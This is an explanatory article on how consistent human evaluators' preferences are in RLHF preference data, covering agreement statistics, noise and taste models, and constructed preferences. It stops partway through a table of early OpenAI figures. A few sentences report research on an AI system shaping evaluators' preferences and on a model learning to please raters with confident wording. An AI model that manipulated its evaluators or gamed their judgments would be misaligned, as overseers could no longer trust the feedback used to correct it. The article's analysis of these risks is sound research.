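# How Stable Human Evaluators' Preferences Are Across Time, Annotators and Context

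## How evaluators' preferences are collected and how their consistency is measured

Developers train and test AI systems partly on human judgments of quality. An evaluator reads a request and two replies from a model, then picks the better reply. This is called a pairwise comparison, and developers can use tens of thousands of them to train a model further. Research papers also call evaluators annotators, labelers or raters.

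An evaluator's preference is stable if they pick the same output when shown the same pair again, and if their pick doesn't change with things that should not affect it, such as the day or the wording of the question. Stability is different from agreement between evaluators, since two people can each be perfectly stable and disagree on every pair, while two others can agree most of the time even though each would change a quarter of their answers on a second look. Both matter when the picks are used to train a model or to show that one model beats another.

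### From picks to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the training method that depends most on these choices. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied it at OpenAI to summaries of Reddit posts. They collected summaries from several sources, including the current model, an earlier version of it and the post's own author, and sent them in pairs to hired labelers. Each labeler first wrote an interpretation of the summaries without seeing the post, then rated on a 9-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. Labelers received written instructions that listed the qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance, with a note that there was no firm rule for trading one off against another. The released dataset holds 64,832 comparisons.

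The researchers also put candidate labelers through paid training and kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. The project's agreement rates therefore come from people whom the team had selected and coached for agreement.

The team then trained a reward model, which takes a post and a summary and outputs a single score. Finally, the team trained the summarizer to produce text that gets high scores, with a penalty for diverging too far from its original version.

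The step from picks to numbers rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the chance that an evaluator prefers one output to another. For an input x and two outputs y₁ and y₂ it reads

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where r is the reward. Equal rewards give a 50% chance. A gap of 0.4 gives about 60%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 1.4 gives 80%. In training, each comparison costs the reward model −log σ(reward of the preferred output − reward of the rejected one). If the model put 80% on the output that the labeler picked, the cost is 0.22; if the labeler picked the other one, it is 1.61. Training adjusts the rewards until the total cost stops falling, which makes it, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, logistic regression on reward differences. Only differences count. Adding 5 to every reward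 leaves every probability where it was, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself.

The Bradley-Terry formula allows for inconsistency because it deals in probabilities, but it can't distinguish between different sources of that inconsistency. A probability of 60% could mean that one evaluator wavers, or that six in ten evaluators are sure of one answer and four in ten are sure of the other. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists differences between annotators as one way real preferences violate the Bradley-Terry assumption, along with cycles, where someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

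Evaluators can also rank several outputs or rate single ones. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, extended the method from summaries to open-ended requests. About 40 contractors ranked several outputs for each prompt, and the team split each ranking into pairs, so ranking four outputs yields six comparisons. These comparisons are not independent, and when the team shuffled them into one dataset as if they were, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. A ranking also cannot reveal circular preferences, because someone who has put A over B over C never gets the chance to prefer C to A. The same contractors rated single outputs from 1 to 7, and the team used these ratings for testing. Developers can train a reward model on ratings too, either by having it predict the score or by turning any two unequal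 ratings for the same prompt into a comparison.

### Why most comparisons have one label

Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison, "in order to maximize label throughput". The InstructGPT team did the same because of cost. With 60,000 judgments, a team can cover 60,000 different pairs once or 30,000 pairs twice. Even doubtful labels have some value for training, since Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out low-confidence labels made the reward model worse.

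A single label does not show how firm the evaluator's preference was. An evaluator who picked the first output may have had a 99% chance of picking it, or a 55% chance. Stiennon and colleagues gave each labeler a shared pool of questions, about 10–20% of that person's work, for calibration. A shared pool shows whether different people agree, but testing whether one person would repeat an answer requires deliberately showing them the same question again.

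Few datasets can be used to measure how consistent annotators are. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for data to test the stability of annotators' answers and noted that in the more widely used RLHF datasets the same person rarely rates the same output again. They chose two others, including PRISM, a collection of conversations that people held with chatbots and rated, which contains some exact repeats. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, wanted to compare groups of annotators and could not use PRISM, because each conversation has one participant and so no two people rate the same item. According to Jha, HelpSteer2, a dataset of scored responses, was also unsuitable because its scores are aggregated and it does not identify annotators.

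### Agreement beyond chance

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two judgments match. It is called inter-annotator agreement when the judgments come from two people, and self-agreement, test-retest agreement or intra-annotator agreement when they come from one person on two occasions. The flip rate is the share of repeated comparisons in which that person's preferred output changes.

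Percent agreement flatters, because two people who guess will match some of the time. Cohen's kappa is the usual correction:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

P_o is the observed agreement. P_e is the agreement to expect if each evaluator kept their own overall mix of answers but dealt them out at random. Suppose two evaluators judge 200 pairs:

| | Evaluator 2 picks the first output | Evaluator 2 picks the second output |
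|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 picks the first output | 73 | 27 |
| Evaluator 1 picks the second output | 27 | 73 |

The two evaluators agree on 146 of 200 pairs, or 73%, about the rate reported among InstructGPT's labelers. Each picks the first output half the time, so by chance they would agree on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of pairs. Kappa is therefore (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46. Two evaluators who always gave the same answer on 46% of the pairs and tossed coins on the rest would also agree 73% of the time.

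Kappa depends on the mix of answers as well as on how often they match. If the same 200 pairs are sorted by which model wrote the output instead of by its position on the screen, and both evaluators favor the newer model 80% of the time, chance agreement becomes 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% and kappa drops to 0.16, though nobody changed an answer. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how AI systems use remembered preferences, contains an extreme case. Of two people who checked 200 pairs of test items, one accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but their kappa was 0 because chance agreement with someone who accepts everything was also 99.5%. Both figures are correct, but with only one rejection among the 200 pairs, the check could hardly show whether the two people would reject the same pairs.

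Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected from drawing pairs at random from everyone's pooled answers. Alpha allows more than two evaluators and missing data, and on a rating scale it can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. For unordered categories with no missing data, as *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) explains, alpha differs from the corresponding kappa only by a small-sample correction to the expected disagreement, and the two converge as the number of items grows. Both are 0.46 on the 200 pairs in the table. On ten balanced pairs with eight matches, kappa would be 0.60 and alpha 0.62.

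### Why figures from different formats do not compare

Two evaluators guessing at random agree 50% of the time when choosing between two outputs, 25% when picking the best of four, and 20% when grading on a five-point scale with each grade used equally often. An agreement of 73% therefore gives a kappa of 0.46, 0.64 or 0.66, respectively.

Correcting for chance does not make the three comparable, because evaluators also do a different task in each format. With four outputs, two may be nearly identical, and an evaluator can keep switching between them while always preferring both to the other two. On a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", an evaluator who moves from "A much better" to "A slightly better" has changed their answer but not which output they prefer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used such a scale and counted repeat judgments as consistent if the same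 response won both times. That standard is easier to meet than an exact match, and a reader who sees only the percentage cannot tell which standard was used.

Evaluators do not always use the whole scale. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), a study of spoken descriptions of video, the Italian annotator never gave five stars on the five-point scale, even to descriptions written by humans.

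Exact matches and average change can also give different impressions of the same ratings. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses from 1 to 5 and later rated some pairs again. They repeated only 16 of 24 overall similarity ratings exactly, which looks shaky, but the mean change was an excellent 0.33 points because the other eight ratings each moved by one point.

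Measured agreement also depends on how ties are handled. Suppose two evaluators compare 100 pairs. On 80 of them both name a winner, and they name the same one 64 times. On five pairs both say "tie", and on the remaining 15 only one of them does. If the analyst drops every pair with a tie, agreement is 64 of 80, or 80%. If "tie" counts as an answer, agreement is 69%. If the interface had forbidden ties and the undecided had tossed coins, it would be about 74%. When Stiennon and colleagues computed agreement with researchers, they ignored the confidence level and excluded comparisons where either side was indifferent. Their rates were therefore calculated in the same way as the 80% in this example and describe only the pairs on which both people had a preference.

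Results can vary much more in real data. Jha used MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair on a five-point scale. The two experts disagreed on about half of the items, so the tie-breaking rule determined the "expert majority" for those items. Under one rule, the expert and crowd majorities picked opposite winners on 2.5% of the items, and under another, on 29.8%. Jha therefore kept only the 2,885 items on which each group was unanimous. On these, the two groups gave different answers 23.6% of the time if a tie counts as an answer, and picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. These are probably the easier items, so Jha treats the 9.2% as a lower bound.

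### Self-disagreement and disagreement between sources

The measures so far describe a single set of answers. Explaining those answers requires the choice probability p, which is the chance that a given evaluator picks the first output when asked about a given pair in given conditions. An evaluator with p = 1 always picks the first output, and one with p = 0.5 is equally likely to pick either.

Ask the same evaluator twice. The answers differ if the first output wins and then loses, with probability p(1−p), or loses and then wins, with the same probability. The expected self-disagreement is therefore 2p(1−p). Now take a second source of judgment, with choice probability q on the same pair. The two sources disagree with probability

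$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) = p + q - 2pq$$

The average of their two self-disagreements is p(1−p) + q(1−q) = p + q − p² − q². Subtract this from the line before and p² + q² − 2pq remains, which is (p−q)². So

$$\underbrace{p(1-q)+q(1-p)}_{\text{disagreement between sources}} = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\big[2p(1-p) + 2q(1-q)\big]}_{\text{average self-disagreement}} + (p-q)^2$$

Suppose one source chooses option A over option B with probability 0.8 and another does so with probability 0.6. The first disagrees with itself 32% of the time and the second 48%, an average of 40%. They disagree with each other 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44% of the time. The extra 4 points are the square of the difference between their choice probabilities, (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04. The other 40 points would remain if the two probabilities were equal and average self-disagreement stayed the same, so someone who saw only the 44% might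 wrongly conclude that the sources have very different preferences.

| p | q | Self-disagreement of each | Disagreement between them | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 18%, 18% | 18% | 0 points |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 32%, 48% | 44% | 4 points |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 42%, 42% | 58% | 16 points |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 18%, 18% | 82% | 64 points |

The two sources can be two people, or one person on two dates, under two wordings of the question, or working unaided and then with an AI system's help. The identity holds for each pair of outputs separately, and therefore also for averages over many pairs. Because the difference is squared, a gap of 10 percentage points between p and q adds only 1 point of disagreement. Squaring also prevents shifts in opposite directions from cancelling out. If a new wording raises the choice probability by 20 points on half of the pairs and lowers it by 20 on the other half,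 the overall rate at which evaluators pick the first output does not change, but the excess disagreement is still 4 points.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved a population version of the same result. When evaluators are drawn at random, the disagreement rate between two different people exceeds one person's disagreement rate with themselves by twice the variance of p across people. If half of the population has p = 0.8 and half has 0.6, the difference is 2 points rather than 4, because two random draws come from the same half of the population half of the time. The paper also shows that single anonymous labels, however many are collected, cannot distinguish between three explanations for an even split on a pair. Every evaluator may be wavering, two camps may hold firm and opposite views, or nobody may prefer either output and the forced choice may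 have produced random answers. Repeat answers from the same people would reveal the camps, and an option to abstain would reveal the indifference. The work is mathematical and was checked only on synthetic data.

### Noise, shift and the trouble with memory

Noise is variation between repeated answers when the choice probability stays the same. A shift is a change in the choice probability. In the identity, noise is the self-disagreement term, and a shift between two dates or conditions adds the (p−q)² term.

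Psychologists who study choices between gambles have long faced the same problem. *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency* (Birnbaum and Bahra, 2012) sets out a true-and-error theory, in which a person holds one true preference throughout a block of trials and reversals within the block are random errors. The true preference may change between blocks. If the error rate is 10%, a person's two answers to the same question differ 18% of the time within a block. If their true preference has reversed by the next block, answers from the two blocks differ 82% of the time, as in the last row of the table. Repeating a question in the same sitting therefore estimates the noise, while repeating it in a later sitting estimates the combined effect of noise and changes in preference.

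Separating annotators' stable opinions from noise can change a result substantially. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) estimated how consistent annotators were with themselves, used that to separate the two, and compared machine predictions with each annotator's stable opinion instead of a single collective label. The score of a classifier for toxic comments fell from 0.95 to 0.73, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

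All of this assumes that repeats are independent, meaning that, given p, the second answer does not depend on the first. Saravanan and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, but it is easily violated. If p changes between sessions, answers within a session resemble each other more than answers across sessions do, so pooling answers from different sessions violates independence, as Birnbaum (2013) argued about true-and-error models.

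Memory is the more common threat. An evaluator who recalls the first answer may repeat it. Suppose this happens on half of the repeats. The self-disagreements in the worked example then fall from 32% and 48% to 16% and 24%, an average of 20%. If the two sources are different people, neither can remember the other's answers, so the disagreement between them stays at 44%. The excess rises from 4 points to 24, and the implied gap between p and q rises from 20 percentage points to 49, which makes the two people look more different than they are. If the two sources are one person under two wordings, memory carries over from one wording to the other. The disagreement between them also halves, to 22%, and the excess shrinks to 2 points, which makes the person look less sensitive to the wording than they are.

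Researchers try to keep evaluators from relying on memory when they repeat a judgment. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants returned after three days and could not see their earlier choices. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity*, annotators judged repeated pairs after a substantial delay, with the two responses in reverse order. But preferences may really change within three days, and the change is then counted as noise. Reversing the order also registers as a flip if the evaluator was choosing by screen position rather than by the text.

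## Four explanations of why evaluators' judgments vary

Instructions, culture, expertise, fatigue and interface design all affect human judgments, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical introduction to the field. Developers still have to work out why two evaluators disagree or one changes an answer. Researchers have offered four main explanations, each with different implications for the choice probability p. If evaluators share one preference but sometimes make mistakes, p is the same for everyone and doesn't change over time. If they have different tastes, p differs between people, but each person's p is stable and usually near 0 or 1. If they form a preference while answering, p depends on how and when the question is asked. If they develop preferences by judging, p changes with practice.

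More than one explanation can apply to the same person. An evaluator may have a firm preference about summary length, occasionally make mistakes, and have no opinion about which of two greetings is friendlier.

### One shared preference plus random error

The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for who is judging or when, so developers who use it to train on pooled labels treat evaluators as interchangeable.

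Averaging reduces the effect of evaluators' random mistakes. Suppose each evaluator independently picks the better of two outputs 75% of the time. A majority of three evaluators then picks it 84% of the time, and a majority of five 90%. A reward model gets a similar benefit without repeated labels because it learns from many similar pairs. If one summary in each of a thousand pairs contains an invented fact, the model can learn how much evaluators mind invented facts from one label per pair, even if a quarter of those labels are mistakes.

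The 75% choice rate also gives the size of the reward gap. Under the formula, it corresponds to a gap of ln 3, or 1.10, while a rate of 95% corresponds to a gap of 2.94. If evaluators always made the same choice, their choices would reveal only the order of the outputs, and no finite rewards would fit best, because a larger gap would always fit better. This view can also be tested. If evaluators pick A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, the two gaps add up to 2.20, so they should pick A over C 90% of the time.

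Errors do more damage when they are frequent or cluster on certain pairs. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, cite a finding that a 10% increase in flipped labels can reduce a trained model's win rate by 30%. They divide annotation into two stages. The evaluator first judges according to a true intention, which follows the Bradley-Terry formula. Then something external, such as a distraction or deliberate tampering, may flip the label. If p is the probability that the true intention favors the labeled winner, and ε is the chance of a flip on that item, the probability of seeing this label is

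$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, this comes to 0.74. Earlier methods gave every comparison the same ε. Xu and colleagues estimate it for each comparison from the lengths of the two responses, how predictable the text is to the model, and how far apart the model scores the two. They expect more errors on long or convoluted text because it is harder to read.

They build this estimate into direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In ordinary DPO, a label has more weight in training when the model assigns it a lower probability. If the model gives the labeled winner only a 10% chance of being preferred, the label's weight is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.2, there is a 69% chance that this label is flipped, and its weight falls to 0.21. At ε = 0.5 the label has no effect, and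 above 0.5 training moves the model toward the labeled loser.

Xu and colleagues prove that, with the right flip probabilities, training on corrupted labels has the same best solution as training on clean ones. They also prove that their estimate of the flip probabilities converges quickly if the model's predictions of the true preferences are accurate. Each guarantee therefore assumes that the other half of the problem is solved. The labels alone can't show how much of the disagreement is error, since a pair on which 74% of labels favor one output could be a clear case with 20% flips or a closer call with none. If many people like short replies, a method that links length to error could treat their preference as error.

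The noise explanation is weakest when evaluators err in the same direction. If most of them favor the longer summary just because it looks thorough, collecting more votes will only reinforce the mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues are open to extending noise models to cover such cases, but argue that the extended models would have to represent the systematic effects of surface features and task design, which do not cancel out.

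### Stable preferences that differ between people

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that most disagreements in preference data come from individual taste rather than annotation error. In one example, someone asks a chatbot whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and gets one reply of 356 words and another of 53. Two careful evaluators could disagree about which reply is better without either making a mistake.

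Zhang and colleagues read 100 contested pairs from each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories in four groups. The first group is requests with several valid readings. For example, when asked to pretend to be a database server, one model describes itself as a server and the other responds with a server's command prompt. The second group is style, which covers length, format, technical depth and aesthetic taste. The third is refusals, including disagreements over which of two refusals is better. The fourth is errors, which one evaluator may notice and another miss, or which both may notice but weigh differently.

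If most disagreement is a matter of taste, the usual majority vote loses information, because it gives a 3–2 split the same training label as a 5–0 vote. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favored one response about as strongly on contested pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed, even when trained on every individual label. They then built reward models that predict a distribution of rewards for each response, with a wider spread where people differ. These models were better at telling contested pairs from agreed ones, scoring 0.16 higher on a scale where chance is 0.5.

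This argument supports pluralistic alignment, a research program that aims to build AI systems that serve people with different values rather than a single average user. Suppose 60% of labels favor a long reply over a short one. If everyone shares a weak preference for the long reply, the model should write long replies. But if 60% of people like long replies and 40% like short ones, always writing long replies gives 40% of users the reply they like less, and the model would do better to ask users which they prefer.

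Each annotator judged a MultiPref pair only once, so an annotator who picked the 53-word reply may like short replies or may just have leaned that way on the day. The researchers identified a plausible reason for each disagreement by reading the responses, and when three of them sorted new examples, they agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. Someone with a real taste for short replies should pick them across many requests and pick this one again if the pair returns. The stable-taste explanation depends on both patterns, and a list of causes cannot establish either.

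### Preferences that form while people answer, or don't exist

Political scientists asked whether survey answers reflect opinions long before language models existed. In a 1964 study, Philip Converse analyzed interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions three times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Gradual changes of mind could not explain this inconsistency. If they had caused it, answers from the second interview should have predicted those from the third better than answers from the first did, but both predicted them equally well.

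Converse proposed that some people held perfectly stable opinions while everyone else answered at random. The model almost perfectly fitted the answers to a question about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power, and fitted the other questions somewhat less well. Converse answered the possible objection that the questions were badly written by pointing out that people who had shown a particular interest in a topic gave much steadier answers to the same questions. He called the unstable answers "non-attitudes" in a 1970 essay, according to the encyclopedia entry *Philip Converse*. Ghafouri and colleagues add that people without an opinion often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid appearing ignorant, and that the distribution of answers changes dramatically when a survey offers a "don't know" option.

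Psychologists found a different kind of instability in people who did seem to have preferences. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked people to choose between two bets and to put a price on each. One bet offered a high chance of a modest win, and the other a low chance of a large one. People who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the riskier one. The researchers explained that people setting a price start from the amount to win and adjust downward, whereas a choice between two bets has no natural starting point. They added that "one need not call this behavior irrational".

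They repeated the experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), gives a typical pair:

- The safer bet had an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24.
- The long shot had a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5.

The safer bet and the long shot are each worth 9 chips on average. People chose them about equally often, but 88% put a higher price on the long shot, as did 87% of those who had just chosen the safer bet. Random slips are a poor explanation, because they pull answers toward an even split. If 88% of people truly preferred the long shot, their choices would have to be nearly random to split evenly.

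The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed an experiment to address thirteen objections to these reversals, including the possibility that people behave oddly when psychologists are running the study. The reversals persisted. A 1990 experiment by Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman traced the cause by adding a sure cash amount to the comparisons. Circular preferences accounted for 10% of the reversals. The other 90% came from a mismatch between choosing and pricing, mostly because people overpriced the long shot. When the prizes were things like a movie pass or a dinner instead of cash, so that winnings and prices were in different units, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

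Slovic also describes a gap between choosing and matching, in which people adjust one option until it is as good as the other. Asked to choose between two highway safety programs, 67% of people picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing value to make the programs equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied a preference for that program. The proposed reason is that people give the most important attribute more weight when choosing, because it is easy to justify a choice that way. Slovic groups rating scales with matching. By this reasoning, an evaluator who considers accuracy most important might give it more weight when comparing two summaries than when scoring each one.

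He concluded that people often build their preferences while answering instead of recalling ones they already had. He quotes a story by Tversky and Richard Thaler about three baseball umpires, the last of whom says of pitches, "they ain't nothing till I call them".

The political scientist John Zaller proposed in a 1992 book that people hold a mixture of considerations and that their answer depends on which ones come to mind. Zaller (2012) credited the book's main ideas to older studies, including Converse's. Under this account, an evaluator comparing two summaries might have ten considerations, six favoring summary A and four favoring B, and answer from whichever comes to mind first. They would choose A with probability 0.6 and, if they judged the pair twice, contradict themselves 48% of the time. If they think of three considerations and go with the majority, the probability rises to 0.67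 and the self-disagreement falls to 44%. If a new wording pushes two of the considerations for A out of mind, an evaluator who uses only one has a 50% chance of choosing A. The evaluator has gained no information and made no mistake in any of these cases.

#### The taxonomy for human feedback

Ghafouri and colleagues apply this literature to RLHF. They argue that the method rests on three assumptions: that each person has a preference about the outputs, that the annotation task captures it, and that combining labels recovers the truth when people disagree. Researchers in pluralistic alignment have challenged the third. Ghafouri and colleagues challenge the first two, and say that developers should test whether a response is a preference before deciding how to combine it with others. They sort responses into four types.

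| Type of response | What lies behind it | Sign to look for | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the evaluator answers because the task requires it | Different answers when the item returns; extreme variation on content that gives no basis for a preference | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A preference assembled on the spot from whatever stands out | Different answers to equivalent wordings | Improve the question; interpret with caution |
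| Measurement artifact | A failure of the measurement, such as a misread task or a criterion that people interpret differently | Illogical answers on clear-cut content; groups that use a criterion differently | Fix the task or screen evaluators |
| Genuine preference | A real value or taste, perhaps not yet firm | Steady answers over time and across wordings; answers that predict actual choices | Train on it; use pluralistic methods |

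Repeat questions won't expose every artifact. Evaluators who want the same things may disagree only because they interpret a word differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another actionable. Each may answer consistently, so their disagreement will look like a difference in taste. Personalizing the model would be the wrong response, since the instructions are at fault. To detect this, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews and differential item functioning analysis, a statistical check on whether different groups use the same question in different ways.

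They tried the taxonomy on repeated ratings in PRISM and on reworded prompts in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. One objection they answer is that their framework makes its own assumptions. They reply that it assumes only that some responses are invalid, while ordinary practice assumes that all of them are valid. Another objection is that repeat questions are expensive, and they reply that making 5% of items repeats would give partial information at modest cost. They concede that nobody knows how common invalid responses are across annotation projects.

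RLHF produces useful models, which looks like evidence that its data are good enough. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the artifacts may be harmless in typical use, that models may learn robust patterns from flawed labels, or that evaluations may share the flaws of the training data. They do not say which is right. If evaluations do share those flaws, a model that learned to please evaluators with confident wording would also score well with other evaluators who like confident wording.

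Inattention is a simpler explanation for many inconsistent answers. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the PluriHarms data excluded annotators who failed attention checks, and that the rest judged clear-cut items sensibly but still gave very different scores to equivalent prompts. This is a good argument, though a person can pay enough attention for easy items and too little for hard ones. They also argue that inconsistent ratings of generic content in PRISM were non-attitudes, while those of value-laden content were mostly constructed preferences. This argument is weaker because their description of a non-attitude already includes content that gives no basis for a preference, so the pattern partly follows from the definition.

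The boundary between these two types is also hard to test. The taxonomy treats changing answers to an identical item as the mark of a non-attitude, but Zaller's evaluator, who has plenty of relevant considerations, would also give changing answers. Instability may not be typical of the judgments that matter most. *Belief systems today* (Kinder, 2006) argued that attitudes held with conviction deserve at least as much attention as non-attitudes. Slovic's claim concerns choices that are complex and perhaps unfamiliar, and choosing between a correct and an incorrect sum is neither complex nor unfamiliar. He also reports that economists eventually eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

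### Preferences that develop through judging

If practice can remove reversals, unstable preferences may be an early stage in forming stable ones. Simon (2008), summarizing earlier research, notes that people often change their preferences while making a decision. *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) proposed that people construct preferences when a type of choice is new to them and settle into stable ones with experience.

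Their first experiment used annoying noises, because they wanted a domain nobody had experience with. Each noise had a loudness, a duration and a number of points, and the researchers told the 84 students that points would determine most of their pay. One group read descriptions of the noises, and another also heard them. A third made easy choices, each between a noise and an otherwise identical one worth fewer points, and the last made hard choices that involved trade-offs. Everyone then made 45 choices among ten new noises and divided 100 points among the ten to show their relative preferences. The researchers counted a violation whenever an earlier choice contradicted these final ratings.

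Total violations did not differ significantly in the planned comparisons, but violations fell significantly over the 45 choices in every group except the one that had started with hard choices. Hoeffler and Ariely concluded that facing trade-offs early had already stabilized that group's preferences. The easy-choice group expressed stronger preferences than the hard-choice group but chose less consistently. An evaluator's confidence may likewise partly reflect how easy the earlier comparisons were.

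In another experiment, 39 students made 12 choices among microwave ovens and then rated the ovens. Violations fell from 60% in the first half of the choices to 49% in the second, and the students got faster. This decline doesn't establish that their preferences settled, because the later choices were also closer in time to the ratings. Preferences that kept wandering at a constant rate would produce the same decline. The hard-choice group in the noise experiment is better evidence, since wandering should have produced a decline there too.

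Hoeffler and Ariely distinguish between consolidating a preference and acquiring a taste, as people do when they start on light, sweet beers and come to prefer bitter ones. The two change an evaluator's probability p of choosing a given option in different ways. If a preference consolidates from p = 0.6 to p = 0.9, self-disagreement falls from 48% to 18%, and early and late answers differ 42% of the time. If a taste reverses from p = 0.2 to p = 0.8, self-disagreement is 32% both before and after, but early and late answers differ 68% of the time.

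*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) deals with the possibility that an AI system itself causes such changes. The usual mathematical model of an AI's decisions, a Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a fixed reward function. The paper adds a variable θ for the person's current preferences, beliefs and emotions, and lets it change along with the state s in response to the AI's action a:

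$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

The reward for an action now depends on which θ is used to score it. A person may dislike a reply today but like it after reading a hundred similar ones. The paper shows that, in this setting, existing alignment methods may systematically reward an AI for questionable kinds of influence. Evaluators who read the same model's replies all day could come to find its style normal, and developers would then train the model on preferences it had helped to form.

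There is little evidence that this applies to evaluators. Hoeffler and Ariely's experiments covered sequences of choices within a study and did not show that settled preferences last for weeks. Practice may also make people consistent by giving them a shortcut. An evaluator who learns to pick the reply with more bullet points will become faster and more consistent without judging any better.

### What each explanation predicts

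Four tests could help to separate these explanations, though on any one test some of them predict the same result. When evaluators judge an item twice in one sitting, random error and Zaller's mechanism both predict that judgments flip at a rate determined by p, because drawing considerations from an unchanged mixture produces random variation. Stable taste and well-practiced judgment both predict few flips. If evaluators disagree with each other more than with their own earlier judgments, that points to taste rather than random error.

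Saravanan and colleagues proved that adding evaluators doesn't explain why judgments split evenly. Discussion can raise agreement because people correct each other's mistakes or because everyone now has the same considerations in mind. Researchers could tell these apart by having several groups discuss the same pair separately. The groups should reach the same answer if discussion corrects mistakes, but may reach opposite answers if the members of each group construct a preference together.

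Rewording an item should not change the choice probability under either random error or stable taste, provided the meaning stays the same. But an evaluator with stable tastes will change their answer if they had misunderstood "helpful" and a clearer wording corrects them. A change after rewording is therefore evidence for constructed preferences only if both versions mean the same thing.

After several weeks, random error and constructed preferences can again look alike if the conditions are the same. Three sessions are better than two because, as Converse found, they help distinguish random variation from a gradual change in preference. An evaluator who stays at p = 0.8 will differ from their first answer 32% of the time in both the second and third sessions. An evaluator who moves from 0.8 to 0.5 to 0.2 will differ from it 50% of the time in the second session and 68% in the third.

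| Explanation | Repeat the item in the same sitting | Add evaluators or let them discuss | Reword the item, same meaning | Return weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared preference plus random error | Flips on close pairs, as often as two people disagree | Majority settles on the shared answer; discussion corrects slips | No change beyond ordinary flips | Same flip rate as before, once memory fades |
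| Stable preferences that differ | Few flips | A lasting split; discussion clarifies it but seldom removes it | No change | Same answers |
| Preferences constructed while answering | Flips if different considerations come to mind | Majority follows what the setting makes salient; separate groups may settle on opposite answers | A shift toward what the new wording makes salient | Changes that follow the setting, with no lasting direction |
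| No preference (non-attitude) | Close to coin tosses, unless people remember or choose by a habit such as screen position | Close to an even split; any agreement after discussion is fragile | Still close to coin tosses | Close to coin tosses |
| Preferences that develop through judging | Flips early on, fewer with practice | Discussion may speed up settling, and people keep the result when asked alone | Shifts for beginners, little change for experienced evaluators | A change in one direction that depends on practice in between, then stability |

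## How often different evaluators agree

Two people who choose between the same two AI outputs agree about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if they guessed. OpenAI's researchers measured similar rates for summaries of Reddit posts in 2020 and replies to open-ended requests in 2022. The rate falls to about 65% when the two outputs are hard to tell apart and reaches 80% or more when one is clearly better.

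Most of the published figures date from before 2025 and are based on outputs from much weaker models than today's. They document how developers collected the data on which RLHF was built. An agreement rate alone fits several explanations of why evaluators vary, but researchers can learn more by comparing groups of evaluators, adding evaluators, or letting evaluators talk to each other.

### The early OpenAI figures

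*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the project that led to the summarization work, had labelers from Scale AI pick the best of four outputs. Their tasks included finding the happiest continuation of a book passage and the best summary of a Reddit post. The team sent 5% of the queries to five labelers each, and two of the researchers later answered 100 of these queries themselves.

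| Who chose | Happiest continuation | Best Reddit summary |
|---|---|---|
| Two people guessing | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38 ± 2% | 46 ± 2% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44 ± 5% | 38 ± 5% |
| Two researchers | 62 ± 5% | 61 ± 5% |

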